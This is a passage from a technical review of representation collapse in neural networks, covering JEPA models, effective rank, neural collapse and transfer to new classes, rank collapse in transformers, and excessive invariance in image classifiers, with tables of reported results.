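| Small | Medium | 0.1798 | 14.49 | 0.737 |
| Small | High | 0.0984 | 16.26 | 0.872 |
| Medium | Low | 0.0149 | 3.92 | 0.433 |
| Medium | Medium | 0.0248 | 5.92 | 0.603 |
| Medium | High | 0.0690 | 14.30 | 0.789 |
| Large | Low | 0.0173 | 4.06 | 0.465 |
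| Large | Medium | 0.0173 | 4.64 | 0.507 |
| Large | High | 0.0307 | 5.92 | 0.586 |

The group with the lowest loss also had the lowest effective rank and the lowest accuracy. Choosing by training loss would have picked the worst of the nine groups, while sorting by effective rank would have put them nearly in order of accuracy. The loss is misleading partly because the network sets the scale of its own targets. Halving every target and prediction cuts the squared error to a quarter without making the predictions any better relative to the targets. The groups also had different amounts of input hidden, so their tasks were not equally hard.

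A lower loss can also accompany a better representation. The team also trained T-JEPA, a larger transformer model for tabular data. Among its groups of runs that had kept a high effective rank, as more of the input became visible, the loss fell from 0.256 to 0.127, while effective rank rose from 17.1 to 27.5 and accuracy from 67.3% to 72.5%. In other settings, T-JEPA ended with a training loss that rounded to 0.000, an effective rank of 4.2 and an accuracy of 28.2%. With a predictor that initially passed its input through almost unchanged, the loss was 0.457, the effective rank 12.5 and the accuracy 43.3%.

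This change to the predictor also helped on images. In a trial on ImageNet, it raised probe accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7% and effective rank from 107 to 189. Adding SIGReg to the standard predictor raised effective rank almost as much, to 186, but raised accuracy only to 29.2%. De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude that on images a high effective rank is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. Their proof covers only the linear model, and the ImageNet trials were much shorter than the usual training.

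### A collapse hidden behind the projector

A regulariser that acts on the projector's output can leave the encoder's representation nearly constant. Suppose the encoder gives two inputs the vectors $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is 0.9998. Many projectors contain batch normalisation, which subtracts the average of the batch and rescales what remains. Here it removes the shared 100 and leaves the second entries as $1$ and $-1$, so the output looks well spread out. Changing the shared 100 to 1,000 would not affect the output, so no loss computed on the output can reduce the shared value.

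*SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in JEPA-style models that learn to predict the results of actions in simulated control tasks. Before training, differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the encoder's output, as in the example. After one pass through the data with an ordinary regulariser, these differences made up only 3% to 5% of the encoder's output, compared with 30% to 42% of the projector's.

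The team's remedy, also called SADL, adds a penalty on the encoder itself. It computes a score $q$ for how much variation the projector's output has and how well that output satisfies its regulariser. A second score $k$ measures how much variation the encoder supplies and passes on. The penalty is

$$\left[\log\frac{q + \epsilon}{k + \epsilon}\right]_+^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The penalty therefore applies only when the encoder supplies too little. The table compares versions of one model, LeWorldModel, on four tasks after one pass through the data. Each trained version had ten random seeds, which the team classified at the end of training by how much of the encoder's output differed between inputs. The training runs in the table used the same implementation of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines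 information from different parts of its input.

| Training | Outcome of ten seeds | Encoder's effective rank | Prediction loss | Success at control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 33.2 | 0.078 | 21.5% |
| No regulariser | 10 collapsed | 69.4 | 6.377 | 24.1% |
| SIGReg | 5 degraded, 5 collapsed | 14.5 | 0.995 | 31.9% |
| SIGReg and SADL | 10 normal | 52.7 | 0.017 | 65.0% |

Among the trained models, lower prediction loss went with better control, the opposite of what happened in De Melo Costa and colleagues' linear models. But the untrained model did worse at control than both failed versions, despite having a lower loss than either.

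Effective rank was highest for the version in which every seed collapsed. Less than a millionth of that encoder's output differed between inputs, and those differences were mostly rounding error, spread over many directions. The formula divides by the total variance, so the result doesn't depend on how large the variation is. A collapse check therefore needs a second number, such as the share of the output that differs between inputs.

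Sun and colleagues got even larger gains with INTACT, a model that chooses actions directly instead of searching through possible plans. Its success rate rose from 45.8% to 95.4%. With a suitable weight, simpler penalties on the encoder also reached about 95% in the same setting, so most of the benefit probably comes from constraining the encoder at all. The adaptive version made the result less sensitive to the weight. On CIFAR-10, where the original model had not collapsed, SADL made no clear difference.

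### Ambiguous text and collapsing targets

Ambiguous targets can add to the pressure towards collapse. In the sentence "She adopted a ___", suppose "dog" and "cat" are equally likely, and the target encoder gives them the values $+1$ and $-1$. The best single prediction is their average, zero, with a squared error of 1. If the encoder moves the targets to $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, the error falls to 0.01. If it gives both words the same value, the error is zero. An ordinary language model avoids this problem by giving each word a probability of one half.

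Dinh and Vo (2026) make this argument in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* and test it with a text JEPA trained on 100,000 sentences. The model's effective rank on held-out sentences, computed from variances, settled at about 4.66 and later fell to 1.57. Training loss decreased during that fall, but validation loss rose sharply when training became unstable, so the failure was visible in validation loss.

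They also pretrained a text JEPA on three million sentences, froze it and fitted readouts. It was 50.0% accurate at telling positive film reviews from negative ones and 33.3% accurate on a task with three labels, no better than guessing. BERT, which learns to predict hidden words, scored 81.9% and 59.7% after pretraining on the same number of sentences.

Results from another method, BYOL, provide some evidence that ambiguity contributes to the problem. BYOL trains a network to match two views using a momentum encoder. Its accuracy on film reviews was 50.2% when the team created the views by hiding words, and 61.8% when they replaced words with plausible alternatives, which leaves less to guess.

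The text model's effective rank dropped from 4.66 as it collapsed. That drop was a warning sign, but the absolute value is not very informative here, because a JEPA that the team trained on images stayed stable and ended with a similar effective rank of 4.7 to 4.85.

### Supervised collapse shows in the loss

Labels make complete collapse easy to detect, because the network can't change them to fit its outputs. If a classifier maps every input to the same vector, its readout gives every input the same class probabilities. With ten equally common classes, its loss can't fall below $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.303, which it reaches by giving each class a probability of 0.1.

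Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, observed this when they trained 192 convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. In 41 of the networks, at least one layer's representations stayed confined to almost a single direction. The failure was visible in both accuracy and loss. All 41 had an accuracy of about 10%, and Gowda and Mittal describe their loss as frozen near 2.303, though the average test loss they report elsewhere for these networks is slightly higher, at 2.44. This kind of collapse is different from neural collapse, in which a classifier compresses each class but keeps the classes apart.

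To detect the collapse, Gowda and Mittal combined effective rank with stable rank, which compares all the singular values $s_i$ of a layer's activations with the largest:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

Stable rank and effective rank are both 1 when all the variation lies in one direction. Both measures were needed because a low stable rank alone can be harmless. One network had a stable rank below 1.2 but an effective rank above 10, and it reached 90.35% test accuracy. A high stable rank doesn't guarantee success either. Eighteen of the 192 networks kept a high stable rank throughout and learned nothing, because their gradients had fallen to zero.

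In a larger experiment on artificial data, 44% of plain networks and 9% of networks with skip connections collapsed. The collapse was already present at the first measurement, after a single training step, so these networks had failed to start learning features, rather than learning them and then losing them.

### A collapse that no added loss term reversed

If a network has already collapsed, adding a penalty for low rank seems an obvious repair. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested this on small language models with 12 or 24 blocks of layers. These models represent a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with one vector for each. Every block adds its result to a skip connection:

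$$x \leftarrow \alpha x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x))$$

Here $\text{Attn}$ is attention, which mixes the vectors of different tokens, and $\text{LN}$ rescales each vector. The skip connection preserves what is distinct about each token. The team trained the models normally with $\alpha = 1$, then gradually lowered $\alpha$ to 0.02. Repeated mixing made the tokens' vectors almost parallel by the last block, a failure known as depth-induced rank collapse.

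This collapse was also visible in the loss, which was between 7.55 and 7.63. A healthy model's loss was about 1.8 lower, and a model that predicts tokens using only their frequencies would have a loss of 7.64. Training for another 4,000 steps did not help.

Hofmann and Mäder then continued training copies of each collapsed model with different added loss terms. With $Q = \sqrt{\text{stable rank} - 1}$, which is zero at full collapse, two of the terms were

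$$1 - \frac{Q^2}{d-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\, s_0 - Q)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $s_0$ is the value of $Q$ in a healthy model. The gradient of the first term fades as the model approaches full collapse, but the gradient of the second keeps its size. Measured at the model's weights, the second term's gradient was typically about 9% as large as that of the main task, compared with 0.3% for the first. Neither restored the rank in any of eight models, nor in ten more that the team trained as a replication. Making the second term ten times as strong didn't work either.

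To separate the tokens again, the model must change its query and key weights, which control what each token attends to. But when all tokens have the same vector, attending to a different one makes no difference, so the task produces almost no gradient for these weights. In 17 of the 18 collapsed models, this gradient was below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with about 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy models. The added term's gradient was large in the early blocks but nearly absent in the late ones, where the collapse became complete.

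The team restored the skip connection by gradually raising $\alpha$ back to 1. All 18 models recovered their rank, but only once $\alpha$ was at least 12 times as high as when they had collapsed. Delay made recovery harder. In the main experiment, setting $\alpha$ straight to 0.3 restored the rank in four of the five 24-block models, but in none of them if they first spent another 500 steps in the collapsed state.

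The rank recovered in 42 runs after the team restored the skip connection, but in all of them the loss stayed between 0.21 and 0.56 above that of a healthy model at the same step. Part of that gap may be due to the training time lost during the collapse.

The team also caused a temporary drop in rank by multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. All eight models recovered their rank without treatment, but their loss ended 0.86 to 1.04 above that of copies trained without the burst. Before running the continuations, Hofmann and Mäder had predicted that models with larger query and key gradients would recover sooner, but the correlation between gradient size and recovery time was only −0.10. The gap in loss between each model and its undisturbed copy correlated much more strongly with recovery time, at 0.79.

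## Classifiers that compress each class, and their failure on new classes

A classifier can map all inputs of the same class to nearly the same vector, although mapping every input to one vector would give it a high loss. Compressing each class this way lowers the training loss and may raise accuracy on the trained classes, but it can cause errors when someone reuses the representation for classes that the training labels did not distinguish.

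### One point for each class

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using three architectures and seven datasets. They continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, a stage they call the terminal phase of training. During this phase, the vectors that enter the readout settled into a regular pattern, which the team named neural collapse:

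- The vectors of each class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and equally spaced around it. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so ten classes sit about 96 degrees apart.
- The readout's weights for each class line up with the class mean.
- The network gives each input the label of the nearest class mean.

Grouping the examples of each class more tightly lowers the loss even when the network already classifies every example correctly. Suppose every example in a task with two labels has a margin of 5. The average loss is then 0.0067. If half the examples instead have a margin of 3 and the other half 7, the average margin is still 5, but the loss rises to 0.025, because reducing a margin from 5 to 3 increases the loss more than raising it from 5 to 7 decreases it.

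Papyan and colleagues measure this tightening by comparing the variation within classes to the variation between them:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the vectors around their class means, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along the directions in which the class means differ. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. For example, if the landbird mean is $(-2, 0)$ and the waterbird mean is $(2, 0)$, the variance between classes is 4 along the first axis. If the variance within each class is 1 along that axis, NC1 is $(1/4)/2 = 0.125$.

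NC1 ignores variation in every other direction. If sparrows are at $(-2, 1)$, finches at $(-2, -1)$, ducks at $(2, 1)$ and gulls at $(2, -1)$, NC1 is exactly zero, yet a linear probe could tell sparrows from finches perfectly. So a low NC1 does not prove that the network has discarded the differences within a class. Complete collapse, in which $\Sigma_W$ itself goes to zero, would remove those differences without raising the training loss.

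Papyan and colleagues argue that collapse brings benefits, including better accuracy on new images. They measured test accuracy when training error reached zero and again at the end of training. It rose for 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. It fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%. They chose the learning rates by test error at the end of training, which biases the comparison towards longer training. All these figures are for classes that the networks trained on.

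### Layers that mostly compress

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues found in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) that compression can begin well before the last layer. They fitted a linear probe to every layer of several trained classifiers. In VGG-19, a plain network with 19 layers, a probe on the seventh layer reached 95% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

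Inside the tunnel, the vectors for each class drew closer together and the class centres moved apart. Masarczyk and colleagues also measured numerical rank, which is the number of singular values of the covariance matrix that are more than a thousandth of the largest. It fell to about ten, the number of classes. Numerical rank takes all directions into account, including those that NC1 leaves out, so the variation within classes along those directions must also have become small compared with the largest variation overall.

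The team then fitted probes to the same networks to classify images from ten classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. In most cases, accuracy on the new classes was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell with the rank. Someone reusing such a network could therefore take the representation from an earlier layer, although finding the best layer requires probes.

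The number of training classes affected the tunnel more than the number of images. In VGG-19, the tunnel began at layer 7 for both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which also has ten classes but five times as many images. In ResNet-34, it began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 for CIFAR-100. Networks trained on only some of CIFAR-100's classes had longer tunnels and did worse on new classes. Adding layers to a simple network only lengthened its tunnel.

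Stopping training as soon as the training error reaches zero would probably not prevent this. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps and stayed low. The tunnel layers also matter for the trained task. Their weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their starting values significantly reduced accuracy.

### Recognising new classes or telling them apart

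Compression can help with a different problem, detecting inputs that belong to none of the trained classes. If the trained classes form tight clusters, an unfamiliar input is more likely to fall outside all of them. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) used four other datasets to measure both detection and transfer (a probe's accuracy on new classes) across the layers of one VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse tended to have better detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse transfer (a correlation of −0.60).

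Because one representation served the two purposes badly, Harun and colleagues built a network with two. The encoder supplies the vectors for transfer. A projector with fixed weights follows it and pushes the classes into the equally spaced pattern of neural collapse, which helps with detection. To keep the encoder from collapsing, they add a term to the loss that depends on each vector's nearest neighbour in the batch of $N$ examples:

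$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \left\| \bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i \right\|$$

Here $\bar{z}_n$ is the encoder's vector for example $n$, scaled to length one. A vector whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away adds 2.3 to the sum, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.01 away adds 4.6. As the distance between two vectors approaches zero, the term grows without limit.

Harun and colleagues report that the method did well at both tasks with several architectures and datasets. This is better evidence that collapse matters than the correlation across layers is, because layers differ in many other ways. But the added term, like the variance and covariance terms in self-supervised training, does not determine which differences the encoder preserves.

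### When collapse carries over to new classes

A theoretical result points in the opposite direction. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse can make new classes easier to learn. They treat the training classes as a random sample from a larger population of classes, much as statisticians treat training examples as a sample from a population of inputs. For two classes whose vectors have means $u_1$ and $u_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the important quantity is

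$$\frac{v_1 + v_2}{\left\| u_1 - u_2 \right\|^2}$$

When this ratio is small, a few labelled examples are enough to tell the two classes apart, because almost every example lies close to its class mean. If the ratio is small for enough pairs of training classes, it is probably small for pairs of new classes from the same population. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) states that collapse on the training data leads to a small error on new classes, even with few labelled examples of them, provided there are many training classes and many examples of each.

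The bird classifier does not meet these conditions. It has only two training classes, and sparrows and finches are subgroups of one of them rather than additional classes of the same kind. A network trained on a thousand species and then used on species absent from its training data would fit the theorem better. Masarczyk and colleagues' results fit this reading, since networks trained on more classes did better on new ones.

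Collapse may not carry over to new images of the trained classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18's vectors collapsed for CIFAR-10 training images but not for test images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so "many examples" may have to mean more than 5,000 per class.

### Each class as a cloud of points

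Comparing layers doesn't show how to choose between two trained networks with similar scores. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements on the original data that would predict which network does better on new classes. They trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the random seed and the optimiser. Every network had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

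Their main measurements describe each class as a cloud of points in activation space. They ask how easily a linear classifier can separate two clouds after a random projection to fewer dimensions. The critical number of neurons, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the separation still succeeds at least half the time. A lower number means that the classes are easier to separate. For $P$ classes, it follows from three properties of the clouds:

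$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}} \left(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}$$

Effective dimension, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of directions in which the points of a class vary, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. Effective radius, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the spread of a class relative to its centre.

Effective utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes more than separating them requires. For example, if the radius shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 while $D_{\text{eff}}$ and $N_{\text{crit}}$ stay the same, the term in brackets grows from 101 to 10,001, so utility falls by a factor of about 100. If every class collapses to a point, utility goes to zero.

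The next table shows how several measurements on CIFAR-10 test images correlated with probe accuracy on CIFAR-100. Each row covers up to 48 networks with the same architecture and optimiser, either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or its variant AdamW. The participation ratio is a simpler measure of dimension that weights all points in a class equally.

| Networks | Test accuracy | NC1 | Participation ratio | Effective dimension | Effective utility |
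|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121, SGD | −0.24 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| DenseNet-121, AdamW | 0.45 | −0.27 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Across all 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and new dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 for effective dimension and from −0.96 to 0.76 for test accuracy. Among the VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, higher test accuracy strongly predicted worse performance on new classes, so the network with the highest test accuracy would have been one of the worst choices for them. The correlation for NC1 also changed sign, so the relationship that Harun and colleagues found across layers does not hold reliably across networks.

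These figures come from the slides that Chou and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. According to one sentence on the slides, larger effective dimension and utility indicate failure on new data. This must be a mistake, because the correlations on the slides are positive and the paper consistently links failure to smaller values.

Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but do poorly on new classes, so a higher dimension is a good sign only when comparing trained networks with similar accuracy. Chou and colleagues suggest that a low dimension means a network relies on few features, as it does when it uses a shortcut, but they leave testing this to later work.

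The geometric measurements also didn't work for every kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as noisy or pixelated ones, ordinary test accuracy was usually the best predictor. The corrupted images belong to the same classes as the originals, so the differences that compression removes matter less. The link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images was weak in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, but their networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy, while Chou and colleagues' networks differed by up to seven percentage points.

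### Two versions of the same network

The PyTorch software library offers many pretrained ImageNet classifiers in two versions, which have the same architecture but different weights. The newer version scores higher on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues measured effective dimension and utility for both versions of 20 architectures, then fitted probes on nine other datasets. They predicted that one version would do better on the new datasets only when both of its measurements were higher by more than the estimation error.

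The table compares the two versions of a small RegNet_X (a convolutional network) and of ViT-H/14 (a large vision transformer). The rule favoured the older version of both.

| | RegNet_X, older | RegNet_X, newer | ViT-H/14, older | ViT-H/14, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.35 | 9.19 | 9.89 | 8.32 |
| Effective utility | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.946 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.04% | 79.67% | 85.71% | 88.55% |
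| Pets | 91.89% | 92.43% | 96.33% | 96.73% |
| Flowers | 88.28% | 79.22% | 99.64% | 99.64% |
| Food | 72.36% | 68.03% | 95.95% | 95.60% |
| Plants, animals and fungi | 39.33% | 32.68% | 59.60% | 69.76% |
| Places | 44.27% | 43.48% | 52.02% | 53.29% |
| Cars | 53.96% | 40.46% | 85.48% | 88.88% |
| Textures | 68.60% | 67.06% | 77.66% | 79.73% |
| Aircraft | 40.37% | 22.99% | 46.91% | 55.17% |
| Skin lesions | 79.45% | 78.26% | 83.98% | 84.75% |

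The newer RegNet_X is 2.6 points better than the older one on ImageNet but 17.4 points worse on aircraft, and it is worse on eight of the nine new datasets. The formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$ helps explain this. If both versions had an effective radius of 1, separating two ImageNet classes would take about 12.1 neurons in the older version and 10.1 in the newer one. The newer version's lower dimension would then make the trained classes easier to separate, even though its representation is less useful for other classes.

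Overall, the geometric rule chose the better version in 73.02% of comparisons and ImageNet accuracy did so in 37.22%, but the two percentages cover different sets of comparisons. Chou and colleagues state that the rule gave a prediction for 15 architectures, which would make 135 comparisons. But the 73.02% is 92 out of 126, and their results table lists only 14 architectures. The slides list a fifteenth, ResNeXt, for which the rule was right on five of the nine datasets. Including it would give 97 out of 135, or 71.9%. The 37.22% matches 67 out of 180, the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures. On the 126 comparisons in the table, ImageNet accuracy was right in 40, or 31.7%.

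A more demanding baseline is to always choose the older version, which is right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67.5%). The geometric rule also picked the older version for 13 of the 14 architectures, so its entire advantage over this baseline comes from a Wide ResNet, for which it picked the newer version and was right on eight of the nine datasets. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, so the 126 comparisons are far from independent. The experiment is good evidence against choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but weak evidence that geometry can be used to identify the networks whose newer weights are better.

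Other geometric measurements and pairs of measurements, including NC1 and the participation ratio, were right in 62% to 76% of comparisons, so the result isn't specific to effective dimension and utility.

The rule did worse on the larger vision transformers. It was right on seven of nine datasets for the smallest of the three, four for the middle one and one for the largest, ViT-H/14. The reason may be that the two versions of a transformer differ in another way than the two versions of a RegNet, as suggested by PyTorch's names for the weights. The older transformer version appears to be a pretrained network with a new linear readout, while all the layers of the newer one were trained further on ImageNet.

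This evidence is all correlational. The newer weights came from different training recipes, which often included more varied image distortions and label smoothing, a technique that trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence. Harun and colleagues note that label smoothing strengthens neural collapse. A recipe could therefore lower the effective dimension through one effect and harm transfer through another.

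The disadvantage also shrank when Chou and colleagues trained all the layers on flowers or cars instead of fitting only a probe. Both versions then reached similar accuracies, although the older one sometimes learned faster. So the choice of weights matters most when the representation stays frozen or there is little time for further training.

### Compression that goes with higher accuracy

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, seems to contradict these findings by linking compression to better performance. The study covers 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. It measures effective dimension by the participation ratio of all the vectors together, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each principal direction:

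$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Total compression is the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's dimension to the first layer's, so a more negative value means more compression. Its correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.65, so networks that compressed more tended to be more accurate. But networks with a higher dimension in the last layer also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.67 after adjusting for network size.

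Both can be true because compression also depends on the first layer. A network that goes from 50 dimensions to 20 has a total compression of −0.92. One that goes from 200 to 40 has −1.61, so it compresses more but still ends with twice as many dimensions.

Yadav's results are compatible with Chou and colleagues' because they concern a different quantity and outcome. Yadav pools all classes, whereas Chou and colleagues measure the variation inside each class. A completely collapsed classifier has no variation inside its classes, but its $C$ class means spread evenly over $C - 1$ directions, so the pooled dimension is $C - 1$, or 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes. A network can therefore compress every class and still have a high dimension by Yadav's measure. Yadav also relates geometry mostly to accuracy on the trained task, which compressing the classes does not harm.

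Neural collapse may also explain why the correlation changed sign for language. Yadav fine-tuned eight models such as BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.96). With two classes, full collapse gives a dimension of 1. The most accurate model had a dimension of 1.27, and the least accurate had 4.43. On a task with three classes, where full collapse gives 2, the most accurate of four models had 1.89. Better models may come closer to $C - 1$, from above when there are few classes and from below when there are many.

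Yadav also claims to show that geometry causally affects accuracy. In one experiment, adding noise to the representations of three CIFAR-10 classifiers raised the representations' dimension and lowered the classifiers' accuracy. But noise directly damages the information in the vectors, so accuracy could fall regardless of the dimension. In the ResNet-18, the strongest noise raised the dimension from about 10 to 229 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In the DenseNet-121, it raised the dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points.

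Another experiment kept only the directions with the greatest variance in the ResNet-18's 512-number vectors. With nine directions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.05 points, and with eight it fell by 3 points. Neural collapse also predicts nine directions for ten classes. Yadav concludes that most of the other directions are uninformative noise. The experiment supports this only for the ten trained classes, because the discarded directions could still help to separate other classes.

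## Different inputs that receive nearly the same representation

A representation can use many directions of activation space and still give two different inputs almost the same vector. A few such pairs hardly affect the training loss. They also hardly affect effective rank and similar measures, because these summarise thousands of inputs at once.

### What a coinciding pair costs

Suppose a classifier has to tell sparrows from finches, and a photograph of each has the same vector. The readout then returns the same probabilities for both. If it gives "sparrow" the probability $p$, "finch" gets at most $1-p$, and the average cross-entropy over the pair is at least

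$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right]$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. No readout can achieve a lower loss or classify both photographs correctly.

If such pairs make up 0.1% of the data, they add about 0.0007 to the mean loss and lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. That drop is smaller than the variation between random seeds in D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

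Sharing a vector raises the loss even less when one label is rare. If 99% of the photographs with that vector show sparrows, the best readout gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.99. The average loss on those photographs is 0.056, although the network misclassifies every finch among them. If the training data contain no finches, sharing the vector doesn't raise the loss at all.

Vectors that are close but not identical leave the readout some room. With two labels, the readout computes one score, $s = w \cdot h + b$, and the scores of two inputs can differ by at most

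$$|s_1 - s_2| \le \|w\| \, \|h_1 - h_2\| = g$$

The readout does best by placing the scores at $g/2$ and $-g/2$, so the average loss on the pair is at least $\log(1 + e^{-g/2})$. If $w$ has length 10 and the vectors are 0.01 apart, $g$ is 0.1 and the loss is at least 0.668, only slightly lower than for identical vectors. To give both correct labels a probability of 0.9, the readout would need a weight vector of length about 440. Whether a distance is too small therefore depends on how large the readout's weights can be. Penalties on large weights limit their size, and rounding limits what they can achieve, because no weight can amplify a difference that the computer has rounded away.

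### Content that changes while the scores stay the same

Researchers studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake, mostly look for tiny changes that alter a network's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for large changes that leave the answer the same. A network is excessively invariant if someone can change what an image shows without changing the network's scores.

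One image classifier can run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as the input image, and reversing the computation recovers the image exactly. With $C$ labels, the first $C$ numbers are the scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. Combining the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then running the network in reverse, produced images that looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, where all thousand scores matched. The ImageNet network had an ordinary validation error of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19.

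Some different images must receive the same scores, since a thousand scores can't distinguish all possible images. More worryingly, images with the same scores include recognisable pictures of different classes. Gradient descent produced similar examples for an ordinary ResNet by adjusting one image until its scores approximately matched those of another.

The invertible network kept the information in the numbers that were ignored for classification. On handwritten digits, a second classifier given only those numbers had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the original scores. The full vectors therefore differed, and only the part used for classification matched. This makes excessive invariance closer to a suppressed feature than to a collapsed region.

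A geometric example from the same work shows how a classifier can have this fault and still score perfectly. Points lie on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The classifier computes each point's distance from the centre but leaves out one coordinate, then checks whether the result is above 5.5. The omission usually changes the distance very little, so the classifier gets every test point right. But changing only the omitted coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

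Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, which doesn't reward the network for including further evidence in the scores once they predict the label. To address this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that classifier fail. On digits, the second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.70%, while the main classifier's error stayed about the same, at 0.38%. Guessing would give an error of 90%, so the ignored numbers still contained a lot of information about the digit.

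The team also tested the remedy on digits with an added shortcut. In one version, the position of a single pixel indicated the class. In the other, each class had its own background texture. For the test, the team removed the pixel from the first version and shuffled the textures in the second.

| Shortcut | Network | Loss | Error with shortcut | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.00% | 73.80% |
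| Pixel | Invertible | Cross-entropy | 0.00% | 57.09% |
| Pixel | Invertible | New loss | 0.02% | 34.73% |
| Texture | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Texture | Invertible | Cross-entropy | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Texture | Invertible | New loss | 0.53% | 59.99% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report that the new loss reduced errors by up to 38 points, but that figure comes from comparing the invertible network with a ResNet. Within the invertible architecture, the loss reduced errors by about 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture.

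Training a network to resist tiny changes to its input can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained this way were easier to fool with changes to an image's content than undefended networks were. This is probably because the training rewards a network for giving the same answer to every image within a fixed distance of a training image, and some of those images can belong to another class.

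### Unfamiliar inputs that land among familiar ones

Some systems check whether an input resembles the training data, so that a person can take over when it doesn't. One method measures how far the network's vector for the input lies from its vectors for training examples. This method fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same vector as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021).

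They studied networks whose readout is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training examples. Part of its training objective encourages collapse. The objective includes a penalty

$$\log \left| K + \sigma^2 I \right|$$

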